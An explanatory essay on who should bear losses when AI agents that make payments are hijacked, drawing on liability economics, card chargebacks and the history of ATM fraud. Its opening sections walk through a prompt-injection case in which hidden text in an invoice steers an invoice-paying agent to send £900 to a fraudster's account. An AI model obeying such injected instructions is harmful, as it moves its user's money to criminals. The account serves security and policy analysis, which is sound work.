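# How liability rules for payment fraud could shape incentives to secure AI agents

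## What is a hijacked agent payment, and who is involved?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as making payments, on behalf of a user, who may be a person or a business. A hijacked agent is one that an attacker has caused to act against its user. When a hijacked agent sends money to a fraudster, the money often can't be recovered by the time anyone notices. Payment law, card network rules and private contracts together determine who bears the loss. This matters for security as well as fairness, because whoever pays for one fraud has a reason to prevent the next. Banks, merchants and consumers have long argued over who should absorb fraud losses, and AI agents bring software companies into that argument.

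### A £900 invoice

Suppose a small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster emails a £900 invoice that looks like one from a regular supplier. The file also contains instructions, in text no human reader would notice, to use new bank details. The agent pays £900 into the fraudster's account. The owner did not click on anything suspicious and never approved the payment.

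The case adapts a hypothetical from Arzu Abbasova's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary published in December 2026 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Abbasova's hypothetical includes the limit and the hidden text but not the £900 sum.

The business is the user. Its owner had signed up for the agent, connected it to the firm's email and bank account, and set the £1,000 limit. The deployer is the company that sells the agent. It turns a model into a product and decides what the product may do, such as whether the agent may pay an account it has never paid before. The model provider trains and supplies the model. One company can be both deployer and model provider, as OpenAI is with the agents in ChatGPT.

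When the invoice arrives, the deployer's software extracts its text, including the hidden part, and sends it to the model with the standing instructions about paying bills. The model outputs a request to pay £900 to the new account. The deployer's software confirms that the request is within the limit and sends a payment order to the sending bank, where the business keeps its money. Because the order arrives through the access that the owner granted, the bank has little to distinguish it from an honest one. The sending bank debits the business and transfers the money to the receiving bank, where the fraudster, or someone who has lent the fraudster an account, withdraws it or moves it on. In Britain the transfer usually takes seconds. If the invoice copied a real debt, the real supplier has still not been paid.

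That is more parties than a payment dispute usually involves. In Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI poses new challenges around online payments*, David Tilbury, a lawyer at the firm, says that liability usually falls among consumers, payment service providers (banks and similar firms) and merchants. For agent payments, he lists the merchant, the payment service provider, the model developer and the deploying business. Leaving the consumer off the second list seems premature, because a user still picks the agent, sets its limits and bears any loss that nobody else accepts.

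### The same loss on a card

Suppose instead that the agent pays by card, and the hidden text steers the £900 to an online shop, which sends goods to the fraudster in good faith. The shop is the merchant, its bank is the acquirer, and the bank that gave the business its card is the issuer. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard carries messages between the two banks and sets the rules they must follow. At checkout, the merchant's request goes through the acquirer and the network to the issuer, which approves it, and the money follows later.

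A disputed card payment can be reversed through a chargeback, in which the issuer takes the money back from the merchant. It begins when the owner spots the £900 on a statement and complains to the issuer. The issuer checks whether the complaint fits a ground that the network recognises, such as fraud or goods that never arrived. If it does, the issuer credits the owner, often provisionally, and sends the dispute through the network to the acquirer, which recovers the £900 from the merchant and commonly adds a fee. The merchant can accept the claim or contest it with evidence, such as proof of delivery or a record that the cardholder passed a security check. If the issuer and acquirer still disagree, the network rules on the case and the losing side pays.

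A merchant that loses the dispute is left without the payment or the goods. *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, warns that financial institutions may also blacklist merchants with unusually high volumes of chargebacks. If the merchant was a front for the fraudster and has vanished, the acquirer generally bears the loss because it has nobody to recover the money from.

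This procedure runs between issuer, acquirer and merchant, so the deployer and the model provider have no part in it unless one of them is the merchant. Bank transfers have no equivalent procedure. In the original version of the example, the sending bank can ask the receiving bank to freeze and return whatever is left in the account, but any further refund depends on the law or on the bank's goodwill.

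### Why the hidden text works

The fraudster hijacks the agent through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content the agent reads, such as an invoice or web page. This exploits the way language models process text, and doesn't require stealing a password or breaking into the bank.

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. The owner's instructions and the supplier's invoice reach the model as one long text, and nothing in the basic design marks the instructions as commands and the invoice as material to work on. As a security official put it in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, "there is only ever 'next token'".

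The warning came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose article on the subject, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, refers in its title to an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and a badly built website runs them. Engineers learned to prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that whatever a visitor types is treated only as data. Language models don't cleanly separate the two, and the centre thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

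Developers have partial defences. They can scan incoming content for suspicious instructions, train models to prioritise their real instructions over apparent instructions in the data, or label the data as data. The attack does not always succeed, and success rates vary considerably between models and products. The NCSC objects that all of these defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one.

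The centre suggests thinking of such a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has authority an outsider lacks and can be induced to use it for the outsider's benefit. In the invoice example, the fraudster has no power over the firm's bank account, but the agent can pay out up to £1,000 at a time. The size of the possible loss therefore depends on what the agent is allowed to do, however good the model is. The owner's limit achieves little here because it caps only single payments, and would let through ten fraudulent invoices of £900 as readily as one.

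### Thefts, hijackings and mistakes

An owner who finds £900 missing knows only that the money went to someone who should not have had it. At least three different failures could have caused this, and people disputing the payment can easily confuse them.

One is credential theft, in which a fraudster obtains a password, a stored card permission or a session token (the data that keeps a user logged in) and orders the payment directly. The agent may have played no part. But if the user has an agent, the thief can also take over the user's account with the deployer, and Hogan Lovells point out that this gives the thief a way into every merchant account the agent can reach.

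In a hijacking, by contrast, all the credentials are genuine and held by the right parties. The attacker has tampered only with what the agent reads. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells say the resulting instruction may be technically valid, with the right token and the right account, yet substantively wrong, because the user never intended that purchase from that seller. It is unsettled whether payment law treats the user as having consented to the purchase.

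An agent can also make a mistake with no attacker involved. It might pay a genuine invoice twice, or misread £90.00 as £9,000 and pay that amount if no limit blocks it. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a user who asks for a family holiday within a budget of $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user had authorised the spending, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Because the money went to honest payees, they may agree to return it. Preventing such mistakes requires making agents more competent, rather than harder to attack.

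The line between hijacking and misjudgement is less clear than these examples suggest. In Wagman's holiday example, the agent also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags, which may be only hard bargaining. But some of the prompt injections that Hogan Lovells describe have equally modest aims. Bad actors use compromised listings, adverts or reviews to nudge an agent towards extra items or a higher price, and a merchant's pushy sales page could have much the same effect. A rule that refunds victims of hijacking but leaves users to bear the losses from ordinary mistakes would need to define when persuading an agent becomes an attack on it. It would also need to deal with false claims, because a customer who regrets a purchase can say "my agent did it", and Hogan Lovells expect some people to exploit that ambiguity.

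The bank's records will often not be enough to tell these cases apart, because a transfer ordered by a hijacked agent can look identical to one ordered by an agent that was merely mistaken. The difference shows up in what the agent read beforehand, which in the example was an invoice with hidden text. Tilbury, at Pinsent Masons, therefore expects firms to keep detailed logs of an agent's inputs and outputs, the payment instruction, and each step in between, with timestamps. The deployer would presumably hold most of these logs, which is awkward if it is also one of the parties that might have to pay.

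### How far agents already pay

In late 2026, agents make few payments, and a person usually still approves each consumer payment. On 13 November, OpenAI launched a payment service for its agents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agents never see the user's card details, every purchase requires a security check, and existing card protections still apply to eligible disputes. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). At launch, the service is open only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

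This kind of human check would give the owner in the invoice example one chance to catch the fraud, but only if the screen showed something wrong and the owner looked. The check may not last. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, and Wagman argues that the check should be removed because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only speeds up checkout.

Figures on actual use are scarce. Visa handled 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents, as Hobart-Williams (2026) reported in October in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, told investors that month that agent payments would remain "very small" relative to the company's whole business through the coming year. Mehra (2026), writing as Mastercard's finance chief in July, mentioned live agent transactions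 around the world in *Earnings review* but also gave no count. The closest available figure is a third-party estimate, which Mastercard cited the same month, that agents mediate 0.4% of global online purchases and 0.2% of their value. If both figures are right, the average agent purchase is about half the size of an ordinary one. Consumers remain wary. In a survey that Visa (2026) published in September, 23% of Americans said they trusted generative AI to handle payments for them.

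Businesses may well be the first to use agents for payments, so an invoice is a fair example. Visa's executives named automatic invoice payments among the first uses likely to gain commercial traction. *AI Agent Completes B2B Supplier Payment in Visa and LianLian Trial* (Grant, 2026) describes a July pilot in which an agent compared suppliers, placed an order and paid for it, all within set spending limits. PYMNTS's *Visa and Ramp Develop AI Agents for Corporate Bill Pay* reports that Ramp, an American company that manages corporate spending, already has agents that process invoices and is building others to pay bills. Visa says it is optimistic about business payments partly because the parties know one another. The fraudster in the example exploits that familiarity by posing as a supplier the firm has paid before.

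With volumes this low, the rules on who pays can still change before large sums depend on them. The companies now designing the technical standards are unlikely to settle the matter among themselves because, in Wagman's words, "every party at the table would prefer the loss to land somewhere else". The owner of the small business could have insisted on approving new payees. The deployer could have built in that check, the model provider could have trained a model that is harder to fool, and either bank could have checked the transfer more closely. All of these precautions require money or time, and each party has less reason to take them when another party bears the loss. If the aim is to reduce such losses, which party should bear the £900?

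## Why does it matter for security who bears a fraud loss?

Economists who study accident law would generally put the £900 loss on whichever party could have prevented it most cheaply. The idea comes from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar whose book *The Costs of Accidents* appeared in 1970. As the judge Richard Posner recounts in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), Calabresi thought accident law should mainly "reduce the sum of the costs of accidents and the costs of avoiding accidents". It would do this by making the "cheapest cost avoider", now often called the least-cost avoider, responsible for the loss. Both costs matter because spending £2,000 to prevent a £900 fraud would increase the total.

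Asking who caused a loss is different from asking who could have prevented it cheaply, and it often has too many answers. In a nineteenth-century English case, a man raised a wall and stacked timber on his roof, and his neighbour's chimneys then smoked whenever the neighbour lit a fire. The appeal judges held that the neighbour had caused the nuisance by lighting the fires. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that both men caused it, since removing either the wall or the fires would have stopped the smoke. Much the same is true of the invoice. The fraudster is to blame but usually out of reach, and the owner, the deployer, the model provider and the banks all had some chance to stop the payment. Because each of them could be said to have caused the loss, a liability rule might instead choose between them by comparing what it would have cost each to prevent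 it.

### When a precaution pays

Coase's best-known example involves cattle that stray onto a neighbour's land and destroy crops. A fence costs $9 a year. Four steers would destroy $10 worth of crops, so a cattle-raiser who must pay for the damage puts up the fence. Three steers would destroy only $6 worth, so the cattle-raiser saves money by leaving the land unfenced and paying the farmer.

A party's expected loss is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. A party will pay for a precaution only if the precaution costs less than the resulting fall in that party's own expected loss. Suppose a precaution costs *c* and cuts everyone's expected losses by *r* in total. Society gains whenever *c* is less than *r*, but a party that bears a share *s* of the losses will buy the precaution only when *c* is less than *s* × *r*. The party's interest matches society's when *s* is 1, but when *s*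 is 0 the party has no reason to buy the precaution at any price, unless something else, such as its reputation, is at stake.

A smaller *s* creates moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears the loss. It requires no dishonesty. Liability can therefore make one party more careful and another less so. In his review, Posner suggests that workers' compensation, which pays injured workers regardless of fault, may even have increased injuries by making workers less careful. He says it is unclear whether the system had any systematic effect, and objects that Calabresi cited no data for his claim that it had made an "enormous" difference to workplace accidents. Evidence for the theory is stronger in ordinary negligence law, where Posner cites research suggesting that liability does reduce accidents, including those on the roads.

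### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 users of an invoice-paying agent each face a 2% chance per year of losing £900 to a hijacking. On average, 200 of them would lose money each year, for a total of £180,000. The model provider could run a filter for hidden instructions, the deployer could check any change to a supplier's bank details before the agent pays, and the users could check every invoice themselves.

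| Who bears the loss | Precaution | Yearly cost | Losses prevented | Losses remaining | Cost plus remaining losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Check every invoice | £150,000 | £162,000 (90%) | £18,000 | £168,000 |
| Model provider | Filter for hidden instructions | £60,000 | £90,000 (50%) | £90,000 | £150,000 |
| Deployer | Check changed bank details | £20,000 | £144,000 (80%) | £36,000 | £56,000 |

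Each party would take its own precaution if it bore the whole loss, because the precaution saves more than it costs. Users would gain only slightly, since each would spend £15 worth of time to save £16.20. The deployer is the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the loss at the lowest cost, and making it liable reduces the total cost to £56,000.

Fraudsters steal less when users are liable (£18,000) than when the deployer is (£36,000), so the amount stolen alone would favour making users liable. But users spend so much time checking that, as a group, they would be better off with less checking and more fraud. Once the deployer's check is running, neither of the other precautions is worth adding, because each costs more than the £36,000 still at risk. The calculation would be more complicated if some precautions worked only when two parties acted together.

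The example also shows when moral hazard does harm. If someone refunds users even a tenth of their losses, checking saves them only £145,800, less than the £150,000 it costs, so they stop checking. This is an improvement if the refunds come from a deployer that bears the whole loss and runs its own check, because the users' checking was unnecessary. If the refunds come from a party with no useful precaution of its own, losses return to £180,000, which is worse than if users had received no refund. A full refund also removes the financial reason to take precautions that require almost no effort, such as setting a sensible payment limit.

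### Strict liability and negligence

A law could make the deployer responsible under strict liability, where it pays for the loss however careful it was, or under negligence, where it pays only if it took less than due care. The law review article *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* summarises the American judge Learned Hand's test for negligence, under which it is negligent to omit a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm. A deployer that skipped a £20,000 check and so allowed £144,000 of theft would clearly fail this test.

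Either rule gives the deployer a reason to run the check. Under strict liability, it spends £20,000 on the check and £36,000 on compensation. Under negligence, it spends only the £20,000, because running the check fulfils its duty, and users bear the £36,000 loss.

Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that the two rules can still differ in how much of a risky activity they encourage. In a competitive market, sellers pass their costs on, so strict liability would add £5.60 a year to each user's subscription, while negligence would add £2 and leave the user with £3.60 of expected loss. A user who knows the risk would count the full £5.60 under either rule. Under negligence, a user who thinks the risk is zero would count only the £2, and may sign up for an agent that isn't worth its true cost. Shavell's example is food poisoning. When restaurants are strictly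 liable, diners don't need to know the risk, because the price of the meal already includes its expected cost.

The weakness of strict liability is that users who can always recover their losses have no financial reason to take care. The law therefore often adds a defence of contributory negligence, which lets the deployer refuse to compensate a careless user. Shavell finds that even with this defence, people may use durable products too much. The owner of a power mower, for example, may mow carefully but too often, because the seller pays for any accidents that still happen. An agent on a flat subscription looks similar, since a user may follow every security instruction and still send it payments that would be safer to make by hand. A charge for each payment would discourage this.

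Negligence has a different drawback. A court must find out what precautions were available, what they cost, and whether the deployer took them. Shavell assumes for simplicity that courts can easily tell whether a party took due care. That is a strong assumption for prompt injection, where no defence is complete and the deployer would presumably hold most of the logs. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to make this inquiry, though it must still decide whether an attacker hijacked the agent.

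### Could the parties bargain their way out?

Coase argued that if people could bargain at no cost, they would reach the most valuable arrangement whoever was legally liable. In that case, the choice of rule would not matter for security. In the example of the four steers, if the cattle-raiser owes nothing for the damage, the farmer will pay for the $9 fence to avoid losing $10 of crops. The fence gets built under either rule, and the law determines only who pays for it.

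In the invented example, if the law leaves the loss with users and they act alone, they bear £168,000 in checking costs and theft losses. If the deployer ran its check instead, they would lose only £36,000, so together they would pay up to £132,000 for a check that costs the deployer £20,000. Any price between those two amounts benefits both sides, and the total cost falls to £56,000. The result is similar if the model provider is liable, since it would pay the deployer up to £114,000 for the same check. The legal rule therefore changes how much money each party ends up with, but not the level of security.

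Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". The parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract, and check that everyone keeps to it, which can easily cost more than the bargain saves. Moving from the users' checking to the deployer's check saves £112,000, or £11.20 per user. A business owner who studied a deployer's security and negotiated better terms would use up £11.20 worth of time almost at once. The bargain therefore doesn't happen, and users keep checking invoices because the law initially placed the loss on them.

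Users don't need to negotiate if they can choose a safer product, but to do that they must know how risky each product is. Shavell illustrates this with restaurants. If diners know the risk at each restaurant, a dirty one loses customers and so has a reason to clean up, even if it isn't legally liable for making them ill. If they know only the average risk across all restaurants, a clean one can't charge more, because nobody can tell that it is clean. Cheaper, dirtier restaurants then keep their customers, and poor hygiene persists.

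Users of AI agents seem closer to the case where people know only the average risk. A business owner may have read that attackers can hijack agents, and may know roughly how often it happens, but be unable to tell which product resists best. Independent test results would help if they were current and easy to compare, and so would a refund guarantee. Shavell notes that customers who realise they can't judge a risk might insist on a blanket guarantee, which in effect makes the seller strictly liable by contract. The deployer then has a reason to run the check even though no user inspects it.

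Coase's argument is more plausible between the companies. A deployer and a model provider already have a contract, and both employ people who understand the technology. If the law put the loss on the wrong company, the two could move it by agreement, though each would still have trouble verifying the other's work. Ten thousand users couldn't easily negotiate such an agreement. The law therefore probably does less harm if it chooses wrongly between the deployer and the model provider than if it chooses wrongly between either of them and the users.

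### Where liability fails to produce care

Liability has other weaknesses even when it falls on the right party, which may be unable to pay in full or may never be sued. Shavell considered both problems, among other factors, when he compared liability with direct safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984).

A firm can't lose more than it has, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the deployer in the example has only £30,000. Without the check, it faces claims of £180,000. Spending £20,000 on the check reduces the claims to £36,000 but leaves the firm only £10,000 to pay them. It loses everything either way, so it gains nothing from the check. Liability insurance could help, but Shavell found in *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) that insurance also changes the incentive to take care, and that the effect depends on how much the insurer knows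 about the firm's behaviour.

Small losses create a less obvious version of the same problem. Someone who has been wronged must decide whether a claim is worth the time and expense, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law*, most people just bear the loss. Few victims would want to pursue a £900 claim against a software company when the technical evidence is disputed. Each victim who gives up reduces the deployer's expected payout. In the example, if fewer than about one victim in seven claimed, the check would save the deployer less than the £20,000 it costs. The deployer would then skip the check even if courts applied the right rule to every case they heard.

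Bank refund procedures avoid some of this because customers can dispute a payment without suing anyone, but someone must pay for staff to investigate disputes and for money lost to false claims. A regulator could instead require the check, which doesn't depend on victims coming forward. Coase was wary of such rules because he thought officials were fallible and faced political pressure, and that a general rule would cover some cases it plainly didn't fit. But he thought regulation could be worthwhile where a problem affects many people and bargaining would be expensive, which describes the situation of the users here fairly well.

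### When the platform writes the rule

Most of this theory assumes that a court or legislature decides who pays. In card payments, however, the networks write many of the rules and have their own profits to protect. In *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms*, Creti and Verdier (2011) modeled mathematically how such a platform would divide fraud losses and examined whether that division would also be best for society.

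In their model, a monopoly platform offers a payment card. Fraudsters intercept each payment with a fixed probability, *x*. Merchants can invest effort, *e*, in detecting fraud, and more effort raises the probability, *q*, of catching it. Undetected fraud causes a loss, *L*, which the consumer, the merchant and the platform share. The law fixes the consumer's share. The platform chooses the merchant's share, *s*, and sets a fee for merchants and a fee for consumers. Merchants then decide whether to accept the card and how much to invest, and consumers choose between card and cash. Everyone is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average gains and losses.

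The simplest version of the model sets the consumer's share at zero. That is close to reality in many countries; in France, consumers bore 2.3% of card fraud losses in 2009. A merchant that accepts the card then chooses the effort at which

*s* × *x* × *L* × *q*′(*e*) = *C*′(*e*).

The left side is what the merchant itself saves from a little more effort, and the right side is what that effort costs. This applies the earlier condition for care to the last pound spent. Raising the merchant's share of the loss increases its saving, so it invests more. In one worked example, doubling the share doubles the effort.

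The drawback of holding merchants liable for fraud is that some stop accepting the card, because liability makes it less profitable. But as the merchants' share of fraud losses rises, the platform has less to cover itself and lowers its fees to both merchants and consumers, so merchants get back part of what they lose. Consumers always bear some of the fraud losses through fees, even when the law says they owe nothing.

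In this version the platform puts the entire loss on merchants, which is also the best allocation for society. This result reflects Creti and Verdier's assumption that only merchants can prevent fraud, which makes merchants the least-cost avoider. If the platform can also invest in detection, it may set the merchants' share of the loss higher than is best for society, because merchants that bear more of the loss gain more from the platform's security, and the platform can charge them for it. The result also depends on merchants being risk-neutral. Merchants that strongly dislike risk may respond to greater liability by investing less, particularly if their effort does little to catch fraud, because the investment is a certain expense and the loss might happen anyway.

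Creti and Verdier define fraud as the unauthorized use of a card, or its details, by someone other than the owner, so their model does not cover a hijacked agent, which uses access that the owner granted. They also hold the rate of attempted fraud fixed, while real fraudsters look for weaker targets. But the conflict of interest carries over to agents fairly easily. A deployer that writes its own terms of service and can check bank details cheaply might prefer to leave the loss with users and sell them the check as an extra.

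Regulators may not be able to solve this by controlling prices. Creti and Verdier extend the model to the interchange fee, which the merchant's bank pays to the issuer on each card transaction and which some governments cap. In a simple example, when the regulator sets a low fee, the platform shifts more of the fraud losses onto merchants, possibly more than is good for society.

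## Did banks protect customers better when they had to pay for fraud?

In theory, a bank that bears fraud losses should guard accounts more carefully than one that can leave the losses with its customers. The best-known evidence comes from cash machines in the 1980s and early 1990s, when American and British banks used similar technology but handled disputed withdrawals very differently.

### Disputed withdrawals in two countries

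American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud, according to *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) by Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who advised customers in several of these disputes. An American judge had taken a similar view in a case that Anderson recounts in *Liability and Computer Security* (1994). Dorothy Judd denied making withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account, and Citibank argued that she must have made them because its systems were infallible. The judge held that this argument placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her.

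British customers complained of "phantom withdrawals", meaning debits they knew nothing about. Their banks told them they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them. Some of these disputes led to criminal charges. In 1985, a court convicted a teenage girl of stealing £40 from her father after her lawyers advised her she had no defence. The theft later turned out to be a clerical error by the bank.

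A group action against the banks began in the High Court in 1992. About 2,000 people sued 13 banks for £2 million in refunds, according to Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015). The banks won. But investigators traced the 1992–1994 wave of phantom withdrawals to a criminal gang, and courts convicted its leaders in 1994, as Anderson, Bond and Murdoch note in *Chip and Spin* (2005).

In principle, the law favoured customers more than this result suggests. In *ATMs*, a web page about the litigation, the claimants' barrister recalls that the banks formally admitted in May 1993 that they had to prove the customer had authorised each withdrawal, and that a computer record of a card and PIN was not enough. In practice, Anderson found, a bank considered that it had proved this once it stated that its computers were working and that it knew of no fraud at that time and place. To rebut this,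 a customer would have had to find a fault in a system that only the bank could inspect.

American banks did not face the avalanche of false claims that British bankers said an American-style rule would bring. One estimate put the cost of customers' misrepresentations at about $15,000 a year for the average bank, although false claims that succeeded are hard to count.

### How dismissing complaints hides weaknesses

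A complaint about a phantom withdrawal is also a report of a possible security failure. A bank that must refund the customer has a reason to investigate, if only to find out whether it can avoid paying, while a bank that can dismiss the complaint may never learn what went wrong. Anderson called this an "intelligence failure", because banks without central records of complaints could not monitor patterns of fraud. He also saw a moral hazard among bank staff, who could steal from customers knowing that the bank would probably disbelieve the victims.

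In Hastings, a bank clerk issued himself an extra card on a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. When the customer complained, the bank didn't believe her. It discovered the thief only because he confessed.

Banks also misread the complaints they did receive. They argued that a computer security problem would cause disputed withdrawals all over the country. Because most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or work, banks concluded that customers had been careless with their cards. But thefts by branch staff also tended to occur at machines near the victim, so evidence of staff theft made banks more confident in their systems.

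Official estimates of the error rate rose once lawyers began to press for evidence. In June 1992, a Treasury minister claimed that there were at most two errors a day in three million cash machine transactions, or one in 1.5 million. During the litigation, that figure became one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson's guess was one in 10,000. At a trial in 1994, it emerged that one bank had another 150 to 200 disputed transactions on its books and had investigated none of them.

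Simple attacks also worked against American banks. In New York, a fired technician watched customers type their PINs, copied account numbers from discarded receipts, and stole more than $80,000 with forged cards. The bank sent many security guards to the area and caught him. Several years later, two men used the same method in England. The bank they hit hardest kept printing full account numbers on receipts until mid-1992, after Anderson had repeated the fraud on television.

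### Did American banks spend less and lose less?

Anderson went further in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), claiming that American banks suffered much less fraud than European banks while spending less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson and Moore repeated this claim about Britain in *Information Security Economics*, writing that banks there "spent more on security and suffered more fraud".

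The 2001 article gives no figures and cites the 1994 journal version of *Why Cryptosystems Fail*. The original 1993 paper has no national totals for fraud or security spending in either country, but it does include a count of hardware security modules, which are computers in safes that handle PINs so that the bank's programmers never see them. At least 1,000 American banks processed their own transactions, but salesmen told Anderson that only 300 processing centres had installed a module by late 1990.

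In *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson added that British banks used these modules while most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software, which he considered a weakness because a programmer who found the key could forge cards. He concluded that British banks invested more in security. This is weak evidence for a difference in total spending because it leaves out other measures, such as the cameras that banks installed at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles. Neither paper gives an American fraud rate to compare with the British one.

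Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics* that the spending gap still puzzled him in 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested that British banks had grown careless because the law shielded them from losses. This explanation is plausible and fits the Hastings case well, but Varian proposed it after the gap had been observed, and nobody had set out to test it.

The papers better support a narrower idea, that liability influenced what banks bought. Anderson argued that British banks wanted the modules mainly to cite when they rejected claims. American banks could not use them that way and generally saw no point in buying them. They bought cameras where fraud was common, because a photograph could show who had taken the money. A deployer that can refuse refunds might likewise spend more on records that help it win disputes and less on checks that stop bad payments.

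### When a correct PIN counts as proof

Until the mid-2000s, British shoppers signed for card purchases. A forged signature had no legal effect, so in practice the banking industry covered losses from fraud with stolen cards. Chip and PIN replaced the signature with a chip in the card and a PIN typed at the till, and also changed what merchants owed. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that a forged signature often looks nothing like the customer's, whereas a stolen PIN is identical to the real one. A bank could therefore argue that whoever entered the right PIN was either the customer or someone who had learned it through the customer's carelessness.

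Halifax made this argument against Alain Job, who sued over eight cash machine withdrawals totalling £2,100 in 2006. The bank maintained that someone had used his genuine card, so he was either attempting fraud or had been grossly negligent. In 2009, the judge accepted printouts from the bank's logs as evidence that the card was genuine. The bank had by then destroyed the card and a code that would have shown whether the cash machine had read the chip or only the magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy much more easily. Job lost, and the judge ordered him to pay £15,000 towards the bank's costs.

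Job was not an ideal claimant. *ATMs* reports that he had gone through nine cards in six years, and that the judge said the case should not serve as a precedent. But a customer with a stronger story would have faced the same difficulty, because the bank held the records and had not kept the most useful ones. A correct PIN was also weaker evidence against the customer than it seemed. Anderson's *The Bank Fraud Resource Page* notes that by 2010, Cambridge researchers had described an attack that made a stolen card work with any PIN. If an AI agent were hijacked, banks could similarly argue that the customer was responsible, because the agent's credentials would be genuine.

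Banks can also refuse a refund because the customer broke a security rule, so it matters whether customers can follow the rules. In *International Comparison of Bank Fraud Reimbursement*, Becker, Hutchings and colleagues (2016) read the terms of 30 banks operating in 25 countries and found most too vague to understand. Six banks banned customers from writing down a PIN. Others allowed it if the customer disguised the number, kept it away from the card, or put it somewhere "safe". HSBC told British customers to keep their security details unique to their HSBC accounts, although the banks' trade association had earlier recommended using one PIN for every card.

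The researchers then showed terms to 151 people in Germany, Britain and the United States, and only 35% said they fully understood them. Americans tended to expect harsher terms than they had. Becker and colleagues argue that it is unfair to make fraud victims prove they followed rules that many people break, and that banks have too little incentive to prevent fraud when customers are liable. They did not measure fraud, so the study can't show whether banks with harsher terms had worse security.

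### American losses by type of crime

Tyler Moore's *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* (2025) applies the incentive argument to cybercrime as a whole. Moore sorted complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) by who usually pays for each type of crime. In 2023, victims reported losing $628 million to crimes for which banks and other intermediaries usually pay, such as card fraud and phishing (fake messages that trick people into revealing passwords). They reported losing $11.5 billion to crimes for which victims usually pay. The largest of these were investment fraud and business email compromise, in which a fraudster deceives a firm into paying a fake invoice, much as in the £900 example.

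Between 2021 and 2023, reported losses fell by almost a third for crimes that intermediaries pay for and rose by more than 70% for the others. Moore argues that intermediaries work hard to stop the crimes they pay for, and that criminals move to the others. Phishing produced almost 299,000 complaints in 2023 but under $19 million in reported losses. He attributes the low losses to two decades of investment in countermeasures.

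He also describes losing $789.99. He approved a fraudulent PayPal request because he misunderstood a text from his wife, and reported it the next evening. PayPal closed the case 18 minutes after opening it, having found "no unauthorized use". The payment took more than another day to clear, but PayPal's first messages did not mention contacting his bank, which might have stopped the payment. A prompt warning would have cost PayPal almost nothing, but it was not going to bear the loss.

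The headline comparison has several problems. A minor one is that the 11 victim-pays crimes in Moore's table add up to only $9.7 billion, so his total seems to include crimes he does not list. Even with the smaller figure, the gap is more than fifteenfold.

A more serious problem is that the data consist of complaints. Someone whose bank has refunded a stolen card payment has little reason to tell the FBI. IC3 recorded only $174 million of card and cheque fraud in 2023, which is implausibly low for a national total. Figures that Anderson and colleagues quoted imply that card fraud in Britain exceeded £500 million in 2004, though Britain has about a fifth of America's population. The true totals in Moore's two groups would be equal if victims reported about 18 times as large a share of unrefunded losses as of refunded ones. Unrefunded victims stay silent too, often out of shame. Fortune's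 *What a fool I was* (2026) puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion and estimated losses at more than $500 billion a year. Nobody knows which group is more under-reported, or by how much.

The crimes also differ in ways unrelated to liability. A card has a spending limit, while an investment fraudster can take a victim's life savings. In the 2023 data, the average reported loss was about $13,000 for card and cheque fraud and $137,000 for business email compromise. Many scams also bypass card issuers. Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.3 billion of the nearly $21 billion in losses reported for 2025, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). Moore replies that these scams often rely on accounts at large cryptocurrency exchanges, which regulators could pressure.

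The liability rule may partly be a result of low losses rather than their cause. Banks may have accepted liability for card fraud because they could control it fairly cheaply, and resisted liability for scams because they could not.

IC3's figures for 2025 support Moore on the size of the gap but not on the trend. The table compares them with his 2023 figures.

| Crime | Who usually pays, according to Moore | Reported losses, 2023 | Reported losses, 2025 |
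|---|---|---|---|
| Non-payment or non-delivery of goods | Intermediary | $310 million | $503 million |
| Card and cheque fraud | Intermediary | $174 million | $282 million |
| Investment fraud | Victim | $4.6 billion | $8.6 billion |
| Business email compromise | Victim | $2.9 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Technical support scams | Victim | $0.9 billion | $2.1 billion |

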